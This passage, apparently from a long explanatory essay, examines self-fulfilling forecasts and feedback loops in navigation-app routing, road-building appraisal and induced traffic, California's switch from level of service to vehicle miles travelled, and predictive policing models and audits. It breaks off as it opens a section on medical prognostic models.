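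Suppose two rival services each guide half of the drivers. If both send half of their users through the tunnel, both groups of users average 45 minutes. If one service instead sends three quarters, its users' average drops to about 43 minutes and the rival's rises to about 49. When each service minimises its own users' average given what the other does, both send two thirds through the tunnel and both groups average nearly 47 minutes. With ten services of equal size choosing in the same way, the average is 55 minutes.

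Competition limits a navigation app's ability to spread drivers across different routes, just as it limits a firm's power over its users in the models of Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner. The traffic researcher Alexandre Bayen has proposed that apps spread drivers out deliberately, but Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) points out that rival companies would have to collaborate.

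Burr and colleagues imagine a similar failure in a "Traffic Swarm", where carmakers and a local authority each manage their own vehicles by fixed rules. One fleet changes lanes to avoid congestion, another treats the movement as an obstruction, the buses slow down, and a jam forms though nothing is blocking the road. They cite *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that such systems can settle arbitrarily far from the best outcome, but that paper studies one predictor and many people whose interests depend on each other. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) provides the theory for several predictors that jointly shape the data, and suggests that a government could stop platforms from manipulating people's preferences to make them easier to predict.

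Góis and colleagues did prove a result that bears more directly on self-confirmation. Suppose 100 commuters share a bridge that jams, for buses as well as cars, unless at least 50 of them take the bus. The bus is slightly inconvenient, so each commuter takes it only when they expect exactly 49 others to, because only then does their own choice prevent the jam. An app forecasts who will take the bus, everyone believes the forecast, and the company retrains the app on what the commuters did.

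If the app forecasts 60 bus riders, all 100 commuters drive, each counting on the others to take the bus. The next forecast is therefore zero. Each commuter now sees that taking the bus alone would not prevent the jam, so they all drive again, and the forecast is correct from then on. A forecast of exactly 50 riders would also have stayed correct, and the bridge would have been clear. Any other forecast leads to zero within two rounds.

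Góis and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, retraining for accuracy leads to the worst outcome with high probability over the starting forecasts. The company cannot tell from accuracy alone that a better state exists, though every commuter can see that a jam is bad. In their experiments, a predictor that accounted for people's responses increased cooperation but lost some accuracy. The theorem assumes people who, unlike real commuters, trust the forecast completely and calculate perfectly.

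### Simulated cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS records and routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, choosing those drivers at random ten times at each step. The remaining drivers took the fastest route with random errors, to imitate imperfect knowledge of the roads.

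They measured route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. This number rose very slightly at low adoption and then fell. The table gives their results for heavy traffic.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Main roads' share of CO₂, from no adoption to full | CO₂ per vehicle as adoption rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 17.6% to 36.3% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
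| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 9.9% to 26.4% | Falls by 19–22% at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% with Mapbox and Bing Maps |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 26.0% to 33.7% | Lowest at 20–70%, depending on the service; with four services it ends above the starting level, by up to 9.1% |

TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed the same pattern as the rest. Concentrating traffic on fewer routes was not harmful in itself. On an artificial grid where all vehicles made the same trip, emissions kept falling as routes converged, and levelled off only when the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first.

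An improvement in the average can conceal local harm. In Milan, emissions per vehicle fell by about a fifth with some services, but emissions on the main roads, about 6% of the network, roughly doubled. Cornacchia and colleagues note that people who live beside such roads, often at the edge of a city, would bear the extra pollution and noise.

The simulation has no feedback loop, because the services recommended routes for typical traffic and did not react to the jams that formed. Cornacchia and colleagues think their estimates are therefore probably too low. The estimates could also be too high, since a live app can divert drivers from a jam it helped to create.

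*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, an earlier study by Google's own researchers (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), reached a more favourable result. It simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that the app's users cut their travel time by 6.5% and their CO₂ emissions by 1.7% on average. The researchers used traffic data from the Covid-19 pandemic and expected larger savings once congestion returned. The Italian results suggest that the savings depend on how many drivers follow the advice.

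### An experiment on real roads

Researchers cannot measure the effect of routing on a whole city by giving a new version of the routing system to a random half of drivers, because both halves share the same traffic. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) explain in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that the choices of people who receive a recommendation also affect those in the control group.

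*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google avoided this problem by changing the routing for entire cities at once. For six months in ten American cities, Google Maps alternated daily between its ordinary routing and a modified version. The modified version steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments per city when a similar route was available, and it changed under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% (0.5% at peak times) across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic.

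These gains are small, but the experiment is strong evidence against the claim that alternatives become impossible to justify. Google tested its router against one that served the whole network, counted the effects on people who did not use the app, and found that the alternative did better. It reported only speed, fuel and emissions, not whether journeys became more predictable or how the extra traffic on outlying roads in Atlanta affected residents there. Outsiders could not have run the test, and according to an SFGate report reproduced in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), Google declined to say whether it had informed city authorities or the drivers.

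Switching every day also cannot reveal slow changes, such as people deciding to drive more often or to live further from work. Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that the rerouting must not be "too successful", because faster roads would attract more drivers until the improvement disappeared.

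## Road building judged by vehicle delay

Transport planners call the extra driving that Bayen expected *induced traffic*, traffic that exists only because someone built or improved a road. Officials noticed it long before drivers had navigation apps. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a paper for Britain's Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) quotes a 1938 official study of the Great West Road in London. When the road opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route. Traffic on the old route did not fall, and both roads grew busier in later years. Car ownership was also rising, so the new road cannot explain all of the increase. But by 1968 the Ministry of Transport was reporting that large schemes often attracted 5–25% more traffic than the normal forecast.

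### Predict and provide

From the 1940s and 1950s, British planners forecast how much traffic would grow, worked out how much road space it would need, and built that space to relieve congestion. Critics later named this approach "predict and provide".

In the late 1970s the ministry stopped allowing for induced traffic in nearly all its road appraisals. Goodwin knows of no published evidence that justified the change. He reports suggestions that it was made to keep the models simple and to strengthen the case for roads that officials thought essential. In 1980 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that objectors could not challenge traffic forecasts at road inquiries, in effect because the forecasts were government policy.

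Leaving out induced traffic biases the decision towards building. Suppose a planner forecasts 1,200 cars an hour on a crowded road, whether or not the council widens it. In fact, congestion would put off 150 of those drivers if the road stayed as it is, and widening it would attract another 100. The planner therefore overestimates crowding on the unwidened road, which would carry 1,050 cars, and underestimates it on the widened road, which would carry 1,300. *Transport modelling in the context of the 'predict and provide' paradigm* (Næss, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) adds that some forecasters simply extend past growth, which earlier road building partly caused. With this method, each round of building raises the next forecast, which is then used to justify more building.

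Næss and colleagues also surveyed 453 planners, modellers, politicians and others in Scandinavia. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that forecasts give objective information about a project's effect on traffic, but 56% agreed that forecasts often serve to justify projects that politicians have already chosen. Interviews suggested that the omission lasted because planners mainly used the models to choose between layouts for a road. Every layout induces about the same traffic, so the error made little difference to that choice, although it matters a great deal when deciding whether to build the road at all.

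The British government eventually asked its Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) to review the evidence. The transport secretary published the committee's report in December 1994 (Hansard, 1994). The committee, which included Goodwin, drew on traffic counts, surveys and computer models, and concluded that induced traffic was real. It also found that in congested cities, small changes in traffic produce large changes in a scheme's benefits, because each extra car on a nearly full road delays many others.

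Official evaluations continued to miss induced traffic. From about 2002, the body now called National Highways, which runs England's main roads, compared traffic on each new road with the original forecast and reported that most schemes showed no sign of induced traffic. But the forecasts were too high, so a scheme could induce traffic that this comparison didn't detect. For example, if a road was forecast to carry 120 vehicles, and would have carried 100 without the scheme but carried 110 with it, the scheme induced 10% more traffic even though the total was below the forecast. Critics instead compared the new roads with unimproved roads in the same region, and found at least as much induced traffic as SACTRA had.

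National Highways adopted a similar comparison in 2024, and Goodwin found it in at least one of the evaluations published in February 2026. That evaluation covered two stretches of the M1 motorway where the hard shoulder had become a traffic lane. Value for money fell from "high" to "low" on one stretch and to "medium" on the other, mainly because journey times had not improved as forecast. The pandemic distorted these figures, so they are weak evidence about induced traffic.

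The high forecasts are also evidence that traffic forecasts do not simply fulfil themselves. Every national forecast from 1989 onwards overestimated traffic growth up to 2025, even though governments had planned roads for the predicted growth. Goodwin mainly attributes the errors to wrong assumptions about income and population growth, and to forecasters' failure to foresee that younger people would drive less.

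### How much traffic new roads create

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured the effect in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They compared the distance that vehicles travelled on interstate highways, the main motorways, with the total length of interstate lanes to estimate the elasticity, the percentage by which traffic rises when lane length rises by 1%.

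Simply comparing road supply with traffic could give the wrong estimate of how much traffic new roads create. The estimate will be too high if governments build roads where traffic is already growing, because it will include traffic that would have come anyway, and too low if they build roads to revive declining cities. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for old maps that predicted where interstates went but, after allowing for population and geography, had no other connection with modern driving. They used a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railway lines of 1898 and explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850. They then estimated how traffic varied with the part of the road supply that these maps predicted.

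The preferred elasticity is 1.03, so adding 10% more lanes increases traffic by about 10% and leaves each lane as busy as before. A plain comparison of cities gives 0.86, and changes within cities over time give 1.00. Using the maps one at a time gives less consistent estimates, 1.10 from the motorway plan and 0.75 from the explorers' routes, though the margins of error are wide. The exact figure is uncertain, but methods with such different weaknesses would be unlikely to all show a large effect if there were none.

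Duranton and Turner estimate that trucks account for 19–29% of the extra traffic, residents who drive more for 9–39%, and people who move to the city for 5–21%. At most 10% comes from other roads.

The loop between road building and traffic explains only a small part of the traffic growth in these data. Average interstate traffic per city more than doubled between 1983 and 2003, while lane length grew by only about 12%. With an elasticity near 1, the new lanes would have added only about 12% to traffic. The evidence that traffic brings roads is also weaker than the evidence that roads bring traffic. New roads did not go mainly to the busiest cities, and Duranton and Turner found that, if anything, they went to places with less demand for driving. However, a Californian study by Cervero and Hansen found that each 10% rise in traffic was associated with 3% more road capacity, according to Access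 Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments*.

Later estimates vary with the place and the method. RAND Europe's *A review of induced travel demand* updated SACTRA's evidence for the British government in 2018. Goodwin quotes its conclusion that induced traffic exists but varies too much for a firm overall figure. A 2025 study of part of Pakistan put the elasticity at 0.6. Næss and colleagues cite 45 Danish projects on which the new road raised traffic by an average of 9% in the first year. On the few roads with longer records, the increase was two or three times as large after four years. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute cites a 2021 study of London's M25 motorway, where widening raised traffic by up to 23% within three years without increasing speeds.

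### What the extra trips are worth

Induced traffic consists of trips that people have decided are worth making. A faster road may let someone take a better job or visit a parent more often, and an appraisal that counted only the added congestion would leave out these gains.

Economists value such trips with the *rule of a half*. Suppose 1,000 drivers spend 30 minutes on a road, and widening it would cut the trip to 20 minutes if nobody else came. But 200 new drivers come, and the trip takes 26 minutes. The original drivers save 4 minutes each, or 4,000 minutes in total. A newcomer willing to spend up to 29 minutes on the trip gains 3 minutes, while one willing to spend no more than 26 gains nothing. Newcomers gain 2 minutes on average, half of what the original drivers save, or 400 minutes in total.

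The scheme is therefore worth 4,400 minutes, compared with 10,000 in a forecast without induced traffic. The newcomers gained 400 minutes but reduced the savings of the 1,000 original drivers by 6 minutes each, or 6,000 in total. The road may still be worth building if it is cheap enough, though pollution and noise would count against it. On an uncongested road, newcomers would delay nobody, so their trips would add to the benefit.

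Delay is also a real problem, even if road building is a poor remedy for it. Duranton and Turner report that the average American household spent 161 person-minutes a day in cars in 2001, and that Americans rank commuting among their least enjoyable activities. They conclude that cities should charge drivers for using congested roads, a policy aimed at reducing delay without relying on more lanes.

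### Grading streets by delay

American planners usually grade a road by its *level of service*, from A for free-flowing traffic to F for severe delay. Hosseinzade, Volker and Evans call it the country's oldest and most common measure of how a project affects transport in *Swapping Level of Service for Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2024). In California it became the standard test under the state's Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of most building projects but never required a test of delay.

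Suppose a project fails if the average delay at a nearby junction exceeds 55 seconds per car. A block of 100 flats in a busy town centre adds 200 three-mile car trips a day and raises the delay from 54 seconds to 56. A hundred houses outside the town add 600 ten-mile trips a day and raise the delay at a quiet junction from 10 seconds to 20. Only the flats fail, although the houses add ten times as much driving.

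The flats' developer may then have to pay for a wider road, sometimes with narrower pavements. The extra lane attracts more cars and makes the street worse for walking. The next developer has good reason to build outside the town, where residents need a car for almost everything. Their longer trips bring more traffic to other junctions, which then also fail the test and need widening. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis* describes the main steps in this process. The test therefore helps create the car-dependent districts where wider roads look necessary.

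Walking, cycling and bus schemes scored badly because reviewers presumed that they slowed cars and therefore treated them as harmful to transport. Suppose a new bus lane delays 600 cars by half a minute each and saves 30 buses 2 minutes each. The lane adds 300 minutes of vehicle delay and saves only 60. But if each car carries one person and each bus carries 40, bus passengers save 2,400 minutes in total, while people in cars lose 300.

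### Two stable ways to travel

Counting people instead of vehicles corrects that error, but it can still favour the wrong scheme. In a simple example, 100 people make the same trip every morning, and ten of them cannot drive. With *D* drivers, a car trip takes 20 + 0.25*D* minutes and a bus trip takes 15 + 0.35*D* minutes. Both times rise with *D* because cars slow down everyone on the road, and the bus time rises faster because buses run less often when fewer people ride them.

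When 90 of the 100 people drive, a car trip takes 42.5 minutes and a bus trip takes 46.5, and no driver gains by switching. A road scheme that saves each driver 1 minute scores 90 person-minutes, while a bus scheme that saves each rider 5 minutes scores only 50, so the council chooses the road. If everyone took the bus, each trip would take 15 minutes, which is better for all 100 people, including the 90 who now drive. That state would also be stable, because if one person switched to driving, their trip would take just over 20 minutes.

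The bus scheme scores 50 on the assumption that everyone keeps travelling as they do now. But saving 5 minutes would cut the bus trip to 41.5 minutes, which is faster than driving. Drivers would begin to switch, and each switch would make the bus faster, until everyone rode it and the trip took 10 minutes. The true saving is 3,290 person-minutes. The council could then withdraw the improvement and people would stay on the bus, since it would take 15 minutes and driving would take 20.

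Road schemes make the better state harder to reach. At first, the bus is faster whenever there are fewer than 50 drivers. Each scheme takes the intended minute off the car trip, but also lowers that threshold by ten drivers. After six schemes, the car trip takes 36.5 minutes with 90 drivers, and the bus would have to become about 10 minutes faster to attract its first driver, compared with about 4 before the schemes. Even if everyone switched to the bus, the change would not last, because a lone driver would take 14.25 minutes, which is faster than the bus.

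Goodwin traces descriptions of this vicious circle to about 1969. In it, growing car traffic leads to worse bus services, and so to still more cars. A real city may not have a second stable state, however. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that cities with more buses had less motorway traffic, possibly because other drivers filled the space that bus riders left. The example does not include people who would start driving when space became available.

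Switching from car to bus may also lengthen the journeys of those who do it. Goodwin's *Beyond 'Predict and Provide'* gives a case in which 5% of travellers switch. Travellers as a whole save an average of 3.7 minutes, but those who switch lose 16.1. Few people would make that change voluntarily, so such a city would need something like a congestion charge.

Traffic can shrink when cities reduce the space for cars. Goodwin and his colleagues collected about 100 cases in which cities had closed roads or given road space to buses, cyclists or pedestrians. The median fall in traffic was 10.6%, which suggests that some dependence on cars is reversible.

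### California changes the metric

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 743 in 2013, largely because grading projects by delay conflicted with the state's climate targets. The law required state officials to find another measure for environmental review, and they chose vehicle miles travelled, the amount of driving that a project adds. The change became compulsory on 1 July 2020. Under the new test, the houses outside the town in the earlier example would score far worse than the flats. Officials also reversed the presumption about bus, cycling and walking schemes, and now assume that these reduce driving unless someone shows otherwise.

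According to the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, more than half of new development could skip the transport analysis, including housing within half a mile of public transport. A city may still approve a project that fails the test. It may also keep using delay in its own planning rules, an exception that has proved very important.

*Using Vehicle Miles Traveled Instead of Level of Service as a Metric* (Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy, 2024) explains that California left the details of this change to local governments. The study covered 274 of the state's 539 cities and counties. Most had adopted their own limits on vehicle miles or were doing so, usually close to the state's recommendations, though smaller and more rural places had more trouble. Every jurisdiction that responded still used level of service outside environmental review.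 Interviewees agreed that the new measure could speed up building in cities but not in suburbs or rural areas.

Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin surveyed local planning directors in spring 2024 for *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?* (2024). *The Role of Level of Service in Post-SB 743 California* (2024), a summary from Caltrans, the state's transport department, reports that 83% of responding jurisdictions still required individual projects to study delay and only 15% had relaxed those requirements. A developer may therefore have to pay for a turning lane even if the project passes the state's test.

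The state had promised that the new analysis would take 80% less time and money than the old one. Because most places now require both analyses, 66% of respondents said the combined cost to developers had risen, and 15% said it had fallen. Respondents in denser places were more likely to report lower costs.

Many planners also reported that the duty to offset traffic effects had shifted from central sites to less dense areas with poorer public transport, as the law's supporters wanted. This is evidence about the rules developers face, but neither study measured whether developers have started building in different places. Interest rates, land prices and other housing laws also affect where people build, so even if building patterns have changed since 2020, the new metric may not be the cause.

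Vehicle miles also fail to measure how well people can reach the places they need, as the U.S. Department of Transportation notes. A town could lower its total vehicle miles by closing a clinic, if patients gave up on treatment instead of driving to the next one. Some local governments may have kept the delay test simply because residents still care about delay.

Better evidence on housing is due by 1 January 2028. According to the California Air Resources Board, a state law requires the housing department to study the measure's use and outcomes by then. Researchers will have to separate the measure's effects from those of a June 2025 law that exempted many urban housing projects from environmental review.

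## Police patrols sent where crime was recorded

Extra police patrols may increase recorded crime with little change in crime itself. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose about 21-fold, from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, far more than marijuana use could plausibly have risen. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, attributes the rise to a change of police strategy, which also moved enforcement from tourist areas and transit stations to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens.

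Predictive policing software uses records like these to forecast where crime will happen. Patrols go where recorded crime is highest, officers there record more crime, and the next forecast is fitted to the new records. The best-known program, PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), divides a city into boxes about 500 feet wide and borrows its formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

expected crime rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes recorded in the box, of θω*e*^(−ω × age of the record).

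Here μ is the box's background rate, θ is the number of further crimes each crime sets off on average, and ω is how fast that effect fades. The formula has no term for the number of officers in the box, so a crime recorded only because a patrol was passing counts as much as any other.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The model makes two assumptions that favour the police, which are that the officer finds crime at its true rate and has no prejudices.

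Suppose the two districts have equal crime. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 30 red balls for A and 10 black ones for the other district, A's long-run share will average 75%. New records don't correct the initial imbalance, because each district produces them in proportion to the patrols it receives.

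Now suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour. At first, B supplies 52.4% of new records. Its share of patrols therefore rises above half, which raises its share of new records further. When B receives a share *x* of patrols, its share of new records is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)),

which is greater than *x* unless *x* is 0 or 1. At 90% of patrols, for example, B supplies 90.8% of new records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100% with probability 1, although patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52.4%.

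The proof describes the limit, which can take extremely long to approach. B's records grow roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, so the urn would need to hold about 3.5 trillion records before B received 90% of patrols. If B had twice as much crime as A, about 9,000 would be enough. When crime rates are close, the starting records affect patrols far more than the drift towards one neighbourhood does. Software that discards old records shifts patrols faster, because each new record then carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being removed each round. Patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier neighbourhood. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

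One correction discards records from a district in proportion to how often patrols go there. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of days in either district. Over 900 days in A and 100 in B, the officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves 9 from each. To apply this correction in the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and adds the new record only if that ball is a different colour from the first. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of the balls then settles at the correct 52.4%.

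Survey statisticians achieve the same effect by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. A police force can apply the correction without seeing the software's code, because the correction only filters the input data. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's published algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio instead of varying wildly between runs. The force must know where its officers went. It must also send some patrols to every district, because reweighting cannot recover crimes from a district that nobody visits. Lenders face a similar limit, since their files don't show how the borrowers they refused would have repaid.

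### Crimes that residents report

Police also learn of crimes from the public, who report them regardless of where police patrol. Suppose patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 20% in B, and residents' reports follow the same rates. In the urn model, B's long-run share of patrols then depends on how much weight the reports carry in the data.

| Weight on residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
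|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% |
| All | 67%, its true share of crime |

Even a modest flow of crime reports prevents complete runaway feedback, but some distortion remains unless the police also adjust the data on crimes that officers discover. Reports limit the distortion more for some offences than for others, because burglary victims often call the police but people who buy drugs do not report their purchases.

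Predictions based on victims' reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only these reports. The simulation predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true level of crime. This bias arises even without feedback from patrols, and discounting records from heavily patrolled places does not remove it.

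Policing can also affect how much crime people report. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household theft, which would strengthen the loop. He also cites an estimate that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Other researchers have disputed that estimate, but if it is right, abusive policing can make a district look safer in the data and draw help away from it.

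### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, without relying on police data. They built a synthetic population matched to the city's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

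They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to find which places it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the arrests without any feedback.

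Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding those extra crimes back into the data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places then widened over the year. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows the effect of extra discoveries but does not estimate how many there would be.

Oakland's police were not using the software, and PredPol objected that it did not offer drug-crime forecasts. Isaac replies that, in emails to San Francisco's police, the company's lobbyist had listed drug crime among its predictions. Another weakness is that the estimates place drug users at home, though people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG, the human-rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, says in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession,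 and that possession is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong.

The direction of the bias depends on the city's records. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that in some cases feedback moved patrols towards white neighbourhoods. They also tested conventional hotspot policing, which guides patrols with simple maps of past crime, and found similar loops, so replacing PredPol's software with an ordinary crime map would not remove the problem. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster.

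### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

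Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on algorithm days and control days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The study found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests, across the divisions or inside the prediction boxes. Total arrests in each division were level or slightly lower on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but recorded crime was also higher. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

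This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests much more racially unequal than an analyst's map did. It cannot show that either map was fair, because both could have sent officers to the same over-policed places. The trial also could not detect a feedback loop that developed slowly. The two methods alternated in the same streets and drew on the same crime database, so any distortion that built up on algorithm days would also have affected the analyst's map. Google's daily switching between routing systems had the same limitation. The policing trial also recorded arrests but not stops and searches that ended without one.

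The forecasts relied mainly on crimes reported by victims, the kind of data for which the urn model predicts the least feedback, so the trial and the Oakland simulation are compatible. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if police feed the software arrests or offences that officers have discretion to pursue. Arrests inside the boxes doubled, so a forecast fitted to those arrests would probably have been more likely to choose similar boxes again.

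Isaac reanalysed the trial and reported that the algorithm significantly raised arrests of Black residents inside the boxes. His test appears to treat arrest rates per 100,000 people as arrest counts. Three arrests in a group of 6,000 people would then count as 50, which would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. His point about what the arrests were for is stronger. In one division, more than 41% were for "quality of life" offences such as loitering and drug possession, and under 11% were for property crime, which the forecasts targeted.

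### Forecasts that nobody used

If police visit a predicted box and no crime follows, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. An auditor therefore needs forecasts that officers ignored. The news organisation The Markup had data on predictions for 38 American jurisdictions, but only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough records of where its officers had gone. Its police had bought Geolitica's software, but between February and December 2018, patrols entered the boxes for only 129 of 23,760 predictions.

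The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counts a prediction as successful if a crime of the predicted type was reported in the right place during the right shift. By this measure, 0.6% of 5,722 robbery or aggravated assault predictions and 0.1% of 10,141 burglary predictions succeeded. Across all the predicted crime types, the software anticipated 34 of 336 reported crimes.

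These rates need to be compared with chance, because a robbery in a given box on a given shift is very rare. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 boxes of the size used in the audit. A box picked at random for a 12-hour shift would have had about a 0.05% chance of containing a reported robbery or assault. By that rough calculation, the software did about ten times as well as chance for those crimes and about twice as well for burglary. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault.

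Chance is an easy standard to beat, however. In Seattle, half of reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of blocks, so a fixed list of those blocks would also have beaten random choice by a factor of about 11. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which has dropped the software, wrote in 2019 that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

The Markup had earlier compared predictions with arrests in 11 departments. Arrest rates in the boxes were the same on days when the software predicted a crime there and on days when it did not. If the forecasts did not change how many arrests officers made, the link from forecasts to arrests in the loop was weak or absent in those departments.

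### Why equal patrols look wasteful

In the urn model, an analyst can correct for uneven patrolling by comparing the number of crimes found per patrol. If two districts have equal crime and A gets nine times as many patrols as B, A will have nine times as many records, but the number of crimes found per patrol will be the same in both. Someone who looked only at the totals would think that moving patrols to B was a waste.

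Crimes per patrol can also mislead if officers behave differently in places marked as dangerous. A senior Los Angeles officer said his colleagues were "hyper-alert" in the predicted boxes, according to Isaac. Suppose officers make two stops per patrol in A, which the software has marked, and one in B, and that one stop in ten uncovers an offence in either district. If all 100 patrols go to A, they record 20 offences. If the chief divides them equally, they record 10 in A and 5 in B. The equal split appears to waste a quarter of the force's effort, although the districts are equally law-abiding. The difference disappears when offences are measured per stop. Counting stops also shows that if every patrol goes to A, officers stop 180 people there without finding an offence and stop nobody in B.

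Counting recorded crime also penalises patrols that prevent it, because a deterred burglary leaves nothing to record. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% at average patrol time with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but Brantingham and colleagues caution that these estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter crimes that victims would have reported, they make the forecast that sent them less accurate, and the drop in reports will send later patrols elsewhere.

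Police managers also create pressures. After Manchester's chief constable made arrests a priority, arrests rose by 52% but charges by only 30%, according to *Policing White Paper*, the British legal charity JUSTICE's response to planned police reforms. Commanders judged by falling crime have the opposite incentive. Isaac cites newspaper investigations that found Los Angeles police had wrongly downgraded more than 14,000 violent crimes since 2005.

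The missing evidence here is easier to recover than evidence about the bus company's lost riders. The unrecorded offences in B still happen, and their victims still live there. A victim survey can find these offences, as can a small share of patrols sent to randomly chosen places.

### Use and law up to 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. The United States has no national ban on predictive policing, though some cities have restricted it, starting with Santa Cruz, California, in 2020. Federal use has spread beyond crime maps. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local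 police. The police then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Finding contraband in these stops could not prove the selection works unless officers also searched some drivers chosen at random.

Britain is expanding these systems. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that in January 2026 the government proposed a national centre called Police.AI and £115 million over three years for new police technology. The plans include £4 million for an AI map of crime hotspots in England and Wales by 2030, and a system to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls, according to The Spectator Australia's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026). West Midlands Police already has a model that predicts knife crime. British forces must follow general law on data protection, human rights and equality,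 but no statute specifically bans predictive policing.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about individuals, so police can generally use software that forecasts crime by place, including the kind that Ensign and colleagues modelled.

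## Medical forecasts that come true because they are acted on

When a hospital stops treating a patient because of a poor forecast, the patient may die as predicted, and nobody can observe what treatment would have achieved. The hospital has no check like the victim surveys that police can use to find crimes their patrols missed. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a prognostic model, which estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as surviving six months, can harm patients by prompting such decisions and still score better than it did before it was used.

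### Two ways to score a forecast

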